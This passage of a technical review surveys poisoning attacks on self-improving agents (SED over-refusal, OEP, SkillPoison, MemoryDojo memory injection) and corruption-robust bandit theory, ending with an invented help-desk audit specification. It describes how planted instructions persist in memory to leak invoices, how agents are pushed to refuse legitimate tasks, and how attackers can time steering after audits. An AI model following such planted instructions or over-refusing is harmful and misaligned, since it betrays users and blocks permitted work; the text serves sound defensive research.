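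Noor and Jiang repeated the experiment ten times with Nemotron, an open model, as the agent. Each time, they tested the agent on five legitimate membership and invitation tasks and four unrelated ones. In the comparison runs, SED had also learned from one injection attack, but a different one from the membership attack.

| | Without the membership attack | After the membership attack |
|---|---|---|
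| Legitimate membership and invitation tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that failed at least one legitimate membership or invitation task | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

SED still blocked the original injection in all 60 trials, whereas the injection had succeeded in all six settings when the agent had no learned rules. The exact drop in legitimate tasks completed is uncertain because results varied between batches. In a second batch, the poisoned agent completed 52% of these tasks, compared with 36% in the first, but all ten runs were again affected.

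One attack was enough, and further attacks did not broaden the rule. Harmless use afterwards raised the success rate to roughly 60–65%. However, SED never deleted the rule, and requests to add several people at once remained a problem.

The released version of SED consults the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes are harmful. A deployed agent has no answer key, so Noor and Jiang used SED's own judge instead. The judge was right, and SED stored and retrieved the rule correctly. SED would have scored perfectly on a security test and on a test of unrelated tasks. An auditor would have noticed the change only by trying legitimate requests of the same kind as the attack, or by reading the rule and seeing that it applied regardless of who made the request.

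### What SED resisted, and what it did to itself

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's instruction into the stored rule, but SED wrote a defensive rule instead of copying the instruction.
- They added many other memories to crowd out a useful rule. SED still found the rule because it searches by relevance.
- They supplied related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe one, but SED kept or strengthened its protection.
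- They planted fake logs and receipts claiming that a harmful action had taken place. The judge looked at what the agent had done and rejected all ten.
- They split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless, and the judge recognized the combined effect in all three cases.

The over-refusal attack also failed against agents that ignored the hidden instruction, because SED has no attack to learn from if the agent does nothing harmful. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each followed none of 16 test injections, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed none of 16 in a separate banking test. Nemotron followed 15 of 16, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, followed 13 of 16. The attack worked on gpt-oss-120b, but less consistently, because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

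A resistant agent is still not completely safe, because SED can write restrictive rules based on its judge's mistakes even when nobody has attacked it. The judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarizing a restricted channel for someone with access. Noor and Jiang observed such errors but did not measure how often they occur. An auditor could look for them by giving the judge harmless but sensitive tasks.

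### Two repairs

One repair gives SED a harmless example alongside the attack when it writes the rule. Seeing both an authorized user adding a colleague and an outsider's hidden request can lead SED to make the rule depend on who is asking. Noor and Jiang took the idea from Membrane, another defence that learns from attacks. They note that poisoning Membrane's memory also increased over-refusal more than it weakened security. With a 20% poisoning rate, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%, while successful attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

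The other repair, which Noor and Jiang call a broadness-check gate, tests each rule before SED stores it. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same type as the harmful action. A rule counts as too broad if it would block these requests, or if it restricts an action such as inviting someone regardless of where the request came from. If so, SED tries up to twice to narrow the rule while still catching the original attack. If both attempts fail, the gate keeps the narrowest version that catches the attack.

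| Legitimate tasks completed after the attack | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52% | 44% |
| Harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Broadness check | 88% | 60% |

Both repairs kept the injection from succeeding, and neither is clearly better. The gate did better on Nemotron by three tasks out of 50 but worse on gpt-oss-120b, where the figures come from only the two tasks that the model could reliably complete without the attack. The gate is more practical in that nobody needs to choose an example by hand. With the gate, Nemotron also completed requests to add several people at once in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten when SED had a single harmless example.

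In the ten Nemotron runs, the gate left 15 rules unchanged because they were already narrow enough. It narrowed nine others and failed to narrow one. However, an agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule clearly allowed it. An auditor therefore has to test how the agent applies the rules as well as read them.

### Rules from frightening examples

Agents that learn from ordinary tasks can also generalize too far. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that review past tasks and write general rules for later ones. The attacker, a user without special access, submits ten cases, each containing a problem, a solution and a warning of a disaster. In one set, an agent books trips without checking the weather, and a hurricane and a blizzard follow. The agent under attack concludes that it must check the forecast before booking any travel. It later does so even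 when a user urgently needs a flight to an indoor meeting.

That rule wastes only a little time and money, but others can do more harm. After a set of medical cases, an agent learned to favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences over the most likely one. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a simple agent and GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The table compares agents that learned from experience, before and after the attack.

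| | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 91% | 40% | 99% | 29% |
| Medical exam questions, correct answers | 87% | 43% | 93% | 69% |
| Tool-use tasks, average number of steps | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The attack depended mostly on the warnings. On the mathematics questions, it succeeded 59% of the time with them and 15% without them. The attack succeeded more often when the agent wrote a general rule, but it still succeeded 47% of the time when the agent only saw the cases and did not summarize them.

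The medical examples published by Wang and colleagues contain false feedback, so they don't show that correct experiences alone can cause this much damage. In one, the solution gives the standard answer but is followed by a warning that this answer is a fatal error. In another, the solution itself is wrong. These examples don't fit the paper's description of its solutions as locally correct, meaning correct for the problem at hand but a poor guide to other problems.

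The agents reviewed the cases, wrote rules and applied them as their designers had intended. Using a second language model to screen the cases for errors and harmful content reduced the attack's success rate on mathematics only from 59% to 40%. The same screening reduced the success rates of four other attacks, which used more openly malicious material, to below 15%. An auditor would have had a better chance of catching the attack by trying each new rule on ordinary problems. Wang and colleagues tested a related defence, in which the agent searches for a wider range of cases before adopting a rule. This lowered the success rate to 37%, and a debate among several agents lowered it to 29%.

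The attack was weak when the attacker's cases made up only a small part of what the agent reviewed, and strongest when they made up all of it. An agent that learns from many users at once may therefore be harder to mislead.

More capable models were no more resistant to the attack. On mathematics, it succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o but only 31% against the smaller GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn and follow the misleading lessons more faithfully. The models that defeated the attack on SED ignored an outsider's hidden instruction, but that ability helps less here because the misleading cases come from a user whom the agent is supposed to help.

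### Skills from selected successes

Some agents learn only from tasks they completed successfully, which they turn into written procedures called skills. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can choose which successes the agent learns from. The attacker looks for tasks where a particular habit helped but would cause mistakes elsewhere. It selects up to 15 such successes from different types of task and attaches notes that credit the habit for the result. It cannot change what the agent did or whether the task counted as a success.

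Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two systems that write skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | AutoSkill, normal | AutoSkill, attacked | Trace2Skill, normal | Trace2Skill, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 94% | 24% | 92% | 13% |
| Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 80% | 58% | 79% | 4% |
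| Write data-analysis code | 54% | 44% | 54% | 36% |

The first two tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Scores of 4% and 13% mean that the poisoned skill consistently led the agent to the wrong answer. But Zhang and colleagues left out question types unrelated to the habit, so scores would probably fall less on a broader mix of questions.

Trace2Skill's accuracy at judging whether two sentences had the same meaning fell to 64% after five chosen successes, 22% after ten and 4% after 15.

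The selection resembles the reordering attacks in the previous section, since every completed task is genuine. But the attack also depended on the notes, which are the attacker's own claims. Without the notes, AutoSkill scored 96% on the first task, slightly better than with no attack. It also scored 96% when the attacker did not combine successes from different types of task. Choosing true examples was not enough to mislead the agent, at least in that test.

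The skill-writing procedures again ran normally, and every task succeeded, so checking task outcomes would not have revealed a problem. An auditor would have had to question the notes or test the finished skill on tasks where the habit is inappropriate.

### Instructions that survive in memory

An agent may also store an attacker's instruction without drawing any general lesson from it. Suppose an email falsely claims that the user wants all outgoing invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that records the claim as the user's preference might leak every later invoice as well. Such attacks have received less attention than ordinary injection. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences concentrate on injection.

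*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 155 series of tasks to measure how long a stored instruction keeps affecting an agent. The attacker adds an instruction to one tool result, usually during the first task, and does nothing more. Each later task starts a new session, so the instruction can affect it only through the agent's memory.

The experiments tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They also used another model to rewrite the instruction repeatedly until it worked better against each system. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

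| Memory system | Original instruction | Improved instruction | Mixed tasks after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Four of the systems stored at least part of the original instruction almost every time, so the differences came mainly from what they retrieved later and whether the agent acted on it. Graphiti, for example, could store an instruction word for word but return only short facts that omitted it.

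In the last column, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations before the attack. These series also mixed different kinds of task, which explains part of the drop in the attack's success rate. But the history also contributed, because the attack succeeded less often against all five systems than in mixed series without a history. For Letta, the rate fell from roughly 15% to zero. Low rates per task can still add up over time. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of the series with a long history.

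Yang and colleagues used each memory system's own storage and retrieval procedures, so the updates ran as designed. The mistake was that text from an outside source was treated as equal to a user's wishes. Recording where each memory came from could help prevent this. In the series with a long history, agents still completed most of their assigned tasks, so testing task success would probably have missed the attack. An auditor would have had to inspect the stored memories or look for actions that no user had requested.

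Deleting the original entry may not remove a stored instruction, because an agent that acts on the instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the instruction too. With the improved instructions, these copies appeared in 37% to 63% of the sessions in which a memory system retrieved poisoned text.

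## Guarantees that cover the inputs as well as the rule

The attacks on agent memory worked although every storage procedure ran as designed. A guarantee that excludes such outcomes has to name the inputs it covers, and it can take either of two forms:

- For every input stream in a named class, the learner's policy stays within a named set of safe policies.
- For every input stream in a named class, the learner's true loss stays below a named bound.

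An ordinary no-regret guarantee falls short of the second form, because it limits only the regret on the feedback the learner received.

A general recipe for bounding true loss comes from Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. In each round, the input comes from an adversary with probability ε and from honest data otherwise. The adversary sees everything the learner has done so far and may submit any data point from a fixed set. To bound the harm, the auditor picks a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the learner. Whatever the adversary's plan, the average loss in the long run is at most

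the largest value of [loss in the current state + expected change in λ at the next update],

taken over all states and all permitted inputs. The bound holds because the changes in λ cancel out over a long run, which leaves only the average loss. A poorly chosen λ gives a bound that is correct but too high to be useful.

For example, a learner might move its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each data point. Suppose honest data average 0, the adversary's points can be at most 1, and the harm is the learner's estimate. If λ is the estimate divided by η, the expression in brackets reduces to ε times the adversary's data point, so the estimate averages at most ε. An adversary who supplies 1% of the data can therefore raise it to 0.01 on average. If the learner accepted values of up to 100, the same adversary could raise it to 1. The limit applies only to the average, and a learner with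 η = 1/2 still moves halfway to a false data point as soon as it arrives.

The learner can reduce the adversary's influence by pulling its estimate towards zero at every step, but this also distorts what it learns from honest data. One setting halves both the adversary's effect and the learner's estimate of the true average. Bose and colleagues show how to compute such bounds for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, and leave larger models to future work.

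### From measured regret to true regret

For a no-regret learner, a short argument connects the regret on the feedback it received with its true regret. Suppose that in each round, before the learner acts, an adversary decides how it would change the reward of every action. Let C be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest of these changes. Now compare the learner with the action that was truly best:

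1. On the altered feedback, the best action's total is at most C lower than its true total.
2. The learner's total on the altered feedback is at most C higher than its true total.
3. The true gap between the two can therefore exceed the measured gap by at most 2C.

So true regret ≤ measured regret + 2C. The same argument works for swap regret, which also compares two actions in each round.

The bound is useful when C is small. With three actions and payoffs of at most 1, exponential weights has regret of at most about 210 after 10,000 rounds. If C is 100, its true regret is at most about 410, or 0.04 per round.

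The bound gives no protection against the million-round attack on UCB1 described in the section on altered rewards. That attacker changed only about 1,400 rewards, but it was ready to falsify the better option's reward in half of all rounds. C is therefore about 500,000, and the bound allows a true regret of a million, which is more than the learner could lose.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes C from S, the sum of the changes the adversary actually makes. An adversary who must commit before the learner acts has to make a change in every round in which it wants an option to look bad. One who sees the learner's choice needs to make a change only when the learner tries that option, which a misled learner rarely does. S can therefore be tiny while C is enormous, so a guarantee against an adversary who sees the choice has to be stated in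 terms of S.

### Learning rules built for a corruption budget

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, started the search for bandit algorithms whose performance worsens only gradually as the total amount of tampering, C, increases. In their model, most rewards are random draws and an adversary alters some of them, as in click fraud. Their algorithm's regret grows linearly with C, and it doesn't need to know C. They also prove that any algorithm with optimal regret on untampered data can be made to incur regret at least proportional to C.

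Their bound multiplies the ordinary regret by roughly KC, where K is the number of options. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) proved a bound that adds roughly KC instead. If the ordinary regret is 500, with two options and C = 100, the earlier bound is 100,000 and the later one is 700, ignoring constants.

These results use C, so they offer little against an attacker who sees each choice. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, design algorithms for that attacker. One of them picks all remaining options in turn and drops an option for good when its average reward trails the leader's by more than twice a safety margin. After N picks of each option, the margin is

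√(ln(2KT/δ) / N) + S/N,

where T is the number of rounds and δ is the accepted probability of error. The first term allows for chance. The second is the most that an attacker with a budget of S can move an average of N rewards.

For the two options in the UCB1 attack, with true averages of 0.8 and 0.5, a learner that allows for S = 1,400 with δ at 5% drops the worse option after at most about 28,000 picks. It loses about 8,500 in true reward, compared with 300,000 for UCB1.

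Even if nobody attacks, the learner needs about 12,500 picks to drop the worse option, whereas about 800 would be enough without the allowance for tampering. If the attacker's budget is larger than the learner assumed, the learner may drop the best option and never try it again.

Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees each of the learner's choices can force a loss of order KS on any algorithm. Roughly speaking, the attacker could have falsified everything the learner saw the first S times it picked a given option. The learner doesn't know which option the attacker targeted, so it has to try each of the K options more than S times.

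The learner also does much worse if it doesn't know the budget. The table shows the smallest bound that Wang and colleagues prove in each case for two options and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Total alteration S | Regret bound if the learner knows S | Regret bound if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 21,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 | 447,000 |

No algorithm can avoid the trade-off between low regret on honest data and resistance to tampering. If an algorithm has regret R when nobody tampers, an attacker with a budget of about R can make it lose a constant amount per round. An algorithm that withstands a budget of S must therefore have regret of about S on honest data. When rewards depend on d features of each option, a budget of about R/d is enough against a learner that doesn't know the budget. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm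 for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) attributes this result to He and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*.

Feature-based learners matter in practice because many services have too many options to try each one repeatedly. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives the best current bound for the hardest version of the problem, in which an adversary also chooses the true rewards. An attacker can do the most damage to standard algorithms by waiting until the learner picks a rarely chosen action, because the rewards of those actions count the most. Di and Gu's estimate limits how much any single reward can count.

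For general sets of actions, their regret bound grows with d√T + dS, compared with √(d³T) + dS for the previous best bound. With 100 features, a million rounds and no tampering, the older bound is a million and the new one is 100,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The tampering term, dS, matches the known lower bound, so it can't be improved much. However, the algorithm has to know the budget, and the version for general action sets isn't computationally efficient.

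### Defences that model the attacker

A defender who knows how the attacker operates can try to work out the true rewards from the false ones. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study this with an attacker that has an unlimited budget. In each round of their experiments, the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that gives its target policy a lead of a certain size. The defender knows this method but has to guess the size of the lead. It then finds all the true rewards that could have produced the rewards it sees, and picks the policy that does best in the worst of those cases.

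Suppose there are two actions, and the defender sees rewards of 0.55 for X and 0.45 for Y. If it guesses that the attacker creates leads of 0.1, it suspects an attack, because X leads by exactly that much. The smallest change that creates such a lead raises X and lowers Y by equal amounts, so the true rewards are 0.55 − x and 0.45 + x for some unknown x ≥ 0. Y's true reward is at least 0.45, while X's could be 0, so the defender picks Y. If it had guessed a lead of 0.05, it would have concluded that the attacker had no reason to interfere, since X's lead is larger than that, and picked X.

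The defender therefore has to learn which guess works. In Nika and colleagues' setup, after each round it observes how well its policy did on the true rewards, and it uses EXP3 to choose among the guesses. Its regret, compared with always using the best single guess, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In one experiment, the defender chose among 20 guesses and improved much faster than a learner that ignored the altered rewards and had to choose among 512 policies.

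They also prove that weaker defences can fall behind the best guess by a constant amount per round:

- **No defence.** The learner trusts the altered rewards and adopts the attacker's policy.
- **Learning only from past true rewards.** The true rewards can change every round, and the altered ones contain information about the current round that this defence throws away.
- **Using the altered rewards without knowing the attack method.** An attacker who switches between two methods can make different true rewards look the same.

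Low regret here means only that the defender does nearly as well as the best defence of this type, which may still incur some loss in every round. The defence also depends on a trustworthy report of the true result, which a learner doesn't have if the attacker can alter every result it receives. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who use methods outside the model.

### Checking inputs before the learner accepts them

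A learner can sometimes use extra resources, such as a secure channel or staff who check records, to ensure that a reward is genuine. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove that an expected number of checks of order log T is enough to restore optimal regret, however much the attacker alters. They also prove that no learner can achieve optimal regret with fewer.

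In the example with averages of 0.8 and 0.5, 325 verified rewards per option put each estimated average within 0.15 of its true value, with an error probability of about one in a million. The learner can then commit to the better option and ignore all unverified feedback. But if customers' tastes change, it will not detect the change without new checks.

A fixed limit on the number of checks weakens the guarantee. Rangi and colleagues show that full recovery from an unlimited attacker is impossible if the limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If the attacker must commit before seeing the learner's choices, a learner with B checks can still keep regret to about T/√B, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, regret would be about 10,000.

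**Gates on factual claims.** A language model that learns from users needs to decide which claims to believe. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested several checks on small open models that learned from a stream of claims. Lies made up 30% of the new facts and lies in the stream, which also contained 100 legitimate updates to facts the model already knew. The basic learner trained on whatever surprised it. The researchers then added three checks:

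1. A simulated judge, right 90% of the time, had to approve each claim.
2. The system held back claims that strongly contradicted the original model's beliefs.
3. An evidence route admitted a held-back claim if a trusted source agreed with it. Such sources existed for half of the claims.

| Checks in use | Lies about known facts that the model believed | Legitimate updates learned | Lies per 1,000 claims accepted |
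|---|---|---|---|
| None (surprise only) | 100% | 99% | 257 |
| Judge | 18% | 90% | 44 |
| Judge and contradiction check | 7% | 24% | 32 |
| All three | 9% | 62% | 24 |

The contradiction check blocked most legitimate updates because it detects claims that disagree with the model, whether or not they are true. The evidence route recovered many of these updates and admitted no lies, but only because the experiment assumed that attackers could not plant sources. When Metales and Grabenheinrich planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the model treated 29% of those lies as true, and the system accepted 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 for the judge alone.

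Real judges made different mistakes from the simulated one. Phi4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, approved only 6% of the lies about known facts, but it rejected every unsourced new fact that was true. It also rejected 70% of the legitimate sourced updates, although its instructions described the source as correct. An auditor should therefore measure how many true claims a gate admits as well as how many false ones it blocks.

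**Gates on memories.** Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, describe a memory system called Curator for agents that run on small devices. It gives each stored entry a score:

(expected usefulness − λ × expected harm) / size in bytes.

Here λ is a weight that the designers choose. The estimate of harm is higher for entries that came from outside, resemble instructions or haven't recurred in later sessions. In the designers' tests, this score cut the success rate of injected instructions from 75% to zero. A filter based on usefulness alone left the rate high, because attackers write poisoned entries to look useful. The designers fixed the weights of the origin check in advance, so an attacker can't retrain it with false feedback.

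An attack might still succeed, even though none did in these tests. In the MemoryDojo experiments, agents that followed a planted instruction often saved their own record of doing so. If Curator treated such a record as the agent's own experience, the instruction would look safer than it is. So every summary or rewrite of a memory has to keep the label that shows where the memory came from.

These gates check whether a claim is true or where it came from, but not how widely the agent should apply a lesson. The broadness check on security rules was meant to do that.

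### Limits that hold whatever the data say

Designers can avoid assumptions about the data by restricting the policy itself. For example, a program outside the learner can check the policy after every update and move it back if it has left the permitted set. If the policy starts inside the set, it will be inside after every check, so the guarantee covers every possible input stream.

**Forbidden and capped actions.** A designer can remove an action or cap how often the learner plays it. If the cap is 5% and each use of the action causes outsiders a loss of 10, their expected loss from it is at most 0.5 per round, whatever the attacker does. However, the learner can't fully exploit the action if it turns out to be the best one, and an attacker can still steer the learner freely among the permitted policies. For a language-model agent, a permission system can block payments to unknown accounts,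 but nobody can list every piece of bad advice in advance.

**Bounded updates.** A cap on each update limits how quickly an approval goes out of date. The exponential-weights learner in the audit section played action C 3% of the time, and its weights could grow by at most 1% per round. Even if C earns the maximum in every round and the other actions earn nothing, the learner will play C less than 10% of the time for about the next 130 rounds.

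A service that runs 500 rounds a minute would need a new check every 16 seconds. If weights could grow by only 0.01% per round, checks could be about 26 minutes apart, but the learner would respond to genuine changes about a hundred times more slowly.

**Rollback.** An operator can save a copy of the learner before each update and restore it if the new version fails a test. Metales and Grabenheinrich intended this to be their main safety check, but it helped little. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the test reduced the share of lies among accepted claims only from 15.3% to 14.7%, and it reduced the share of new facts learned from 67% to 40%. The test used facts unrelated to the incoming claims, and a lie about one fact hardly affects the model's answers about others. They suggest that questions close to each new claim might work better, but did not try this.

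The chance that repeated policy-level audits will find a harmful behaviour depends on how often it occurs in the tested situations. If the learner misbehaves in 1% of situations, 300 random tests will catch it at least once 95% of the time. If it misbehaves in one situation in 10,000, they will catch it only 3% of the time. A hidden trigger or a single false belief may be rarer still, so testers need to target the harms they most want to exclude. An attacker who knows the timetable can also wait until an audit has just finished before steering the learner, which is a reason to schedule audits at random.

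### Whether secrecy helps

Hiding the learning rule gives a learner little protection, because the attack by Ma and Zhou works against any low-regret bandit algorithm. The difficulty of finding an optimal attack plan doesn't help much either, since a mediocre plan can still do a lot of harm.

Bose and colleagues put no limits on what their adversary knows, citing earlier work in which attackers inferred a model's hidden parameters from its outputs alone. This assumption is sensible for an audit because a guarantee that depends on a secret no longer holds once the secret is known.

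Secrecy can still make attacks less efficient. An attacker with access to the model that Metales and Grabenheinrich used could test lies in advance and submit only those that passed the contradiction check. With phi4 as the judge, 11.5% of the submitted lies then passed both checks, compared with 2.6% without advance testing. But many systems build on open models, which attackers can download.

Fresh randomness is a more reliable secret, because the designer can publish the rule without revealing the next draw. Liu and colleagues show how much randomness helps when the attacker must commit to its changes before seeing the learner's choice. Without randomness, the attacker can predict that choice and alter only its reward, so tampering of size C can make the learner lose about dC in reward, where d is the number of features. A randomized algorithm reduces this loss to about √d × C, which is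 ten times smaller with 100 features. The advantage disappears if the attacker sees the choice before altering the reward.

An operator therefore gains more from hiding its random draws, test questions and audit times than from hiding the rule. Auditors can then examine the rule without weakening the defence.

### An audit specification for a help-desk learner

In an invented example, a help desk for a household device uses an automated system that answers each fault report with one of four standard replies. The customer later reports whether the reply solved the problem. The system will handle a million customers, and it uses the elimination rule of Wang and colleagues with a tampering budget S of 1,000 and an error probability δ of 5%.

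To guarantee the rule, the developer must show that the program calculates the averages and safety margins correctly and tries all remaining replies equally often. The program should also try them in random order, which makes it harder for anyone to direct the easy cases to a favoured reply.

The auditor can then derive a bound on the true loss. If the system is still using a reply after N picks, that reply's success rate is at most about four safety margins below the best reply's, so those picks lose at most 4√(18.9 × N) + 4S solved problems. Over the three worse replies, the first term, which accounts for chance, adds up to about 30,000, and the second, which accounts for tampering, adds up to 12,000. With 95% probability, the system therefore solves at most about 42,000 fewer problems than it would have by always sending the best reply.

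**The inputs.** The bound covers streams in which each reply has a fixed success rate and false reports change no more than 1,000 ratings. The developer has to support both conditions with evidence:

- Each registered device can submit at most five ratings, and the operator has grounds to believe that attackers control at most 200 devices. Together, these limits give the budget of 1,000.
- The system starts learning afresh after every software update to the device, because an update may change which reply works.
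- Missing ratings are about equally common for all four replies and don't depend on whether the reply worked. Otherwise, selective silence could mislead the learner without a single false report.

The learner always divides customers evenly among the replies it has not yet dropped, so with four replies it can reach only 15 policies, and the auditor can examine them all. Four of these policies send the same reply to everyone, so each reply has to be acceptable even if every customer gets it. A fifth reply, which tells customers to reset the device and erase their data, fails this test even though many customers would rate it highly. The developer removes it from the list, and a separate program blocks it.

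The operator checks 3,000 ratings, chosen at random after they arrive, against fault logs that customers can't edit. Retrieving a log takes staff time, so the learner can't use one for every rating. If all 3,000 match, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all ratings are false, which is the assumed limit of 1,000 in a million. The checks must continue throughout the period because an attacker may concentrate on the early rounds. Staff should also check another sample before the system permanently drops any reply.

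One false rating among the 3,000 would raise the upper estimate to about 1,600 in a million. The operator must then stop eliminating replies, recalculate the margins with the larger budget and restore any reply that the system would have kept under the new margins. The bound on the loss rises from 42,000 to about 49,000.
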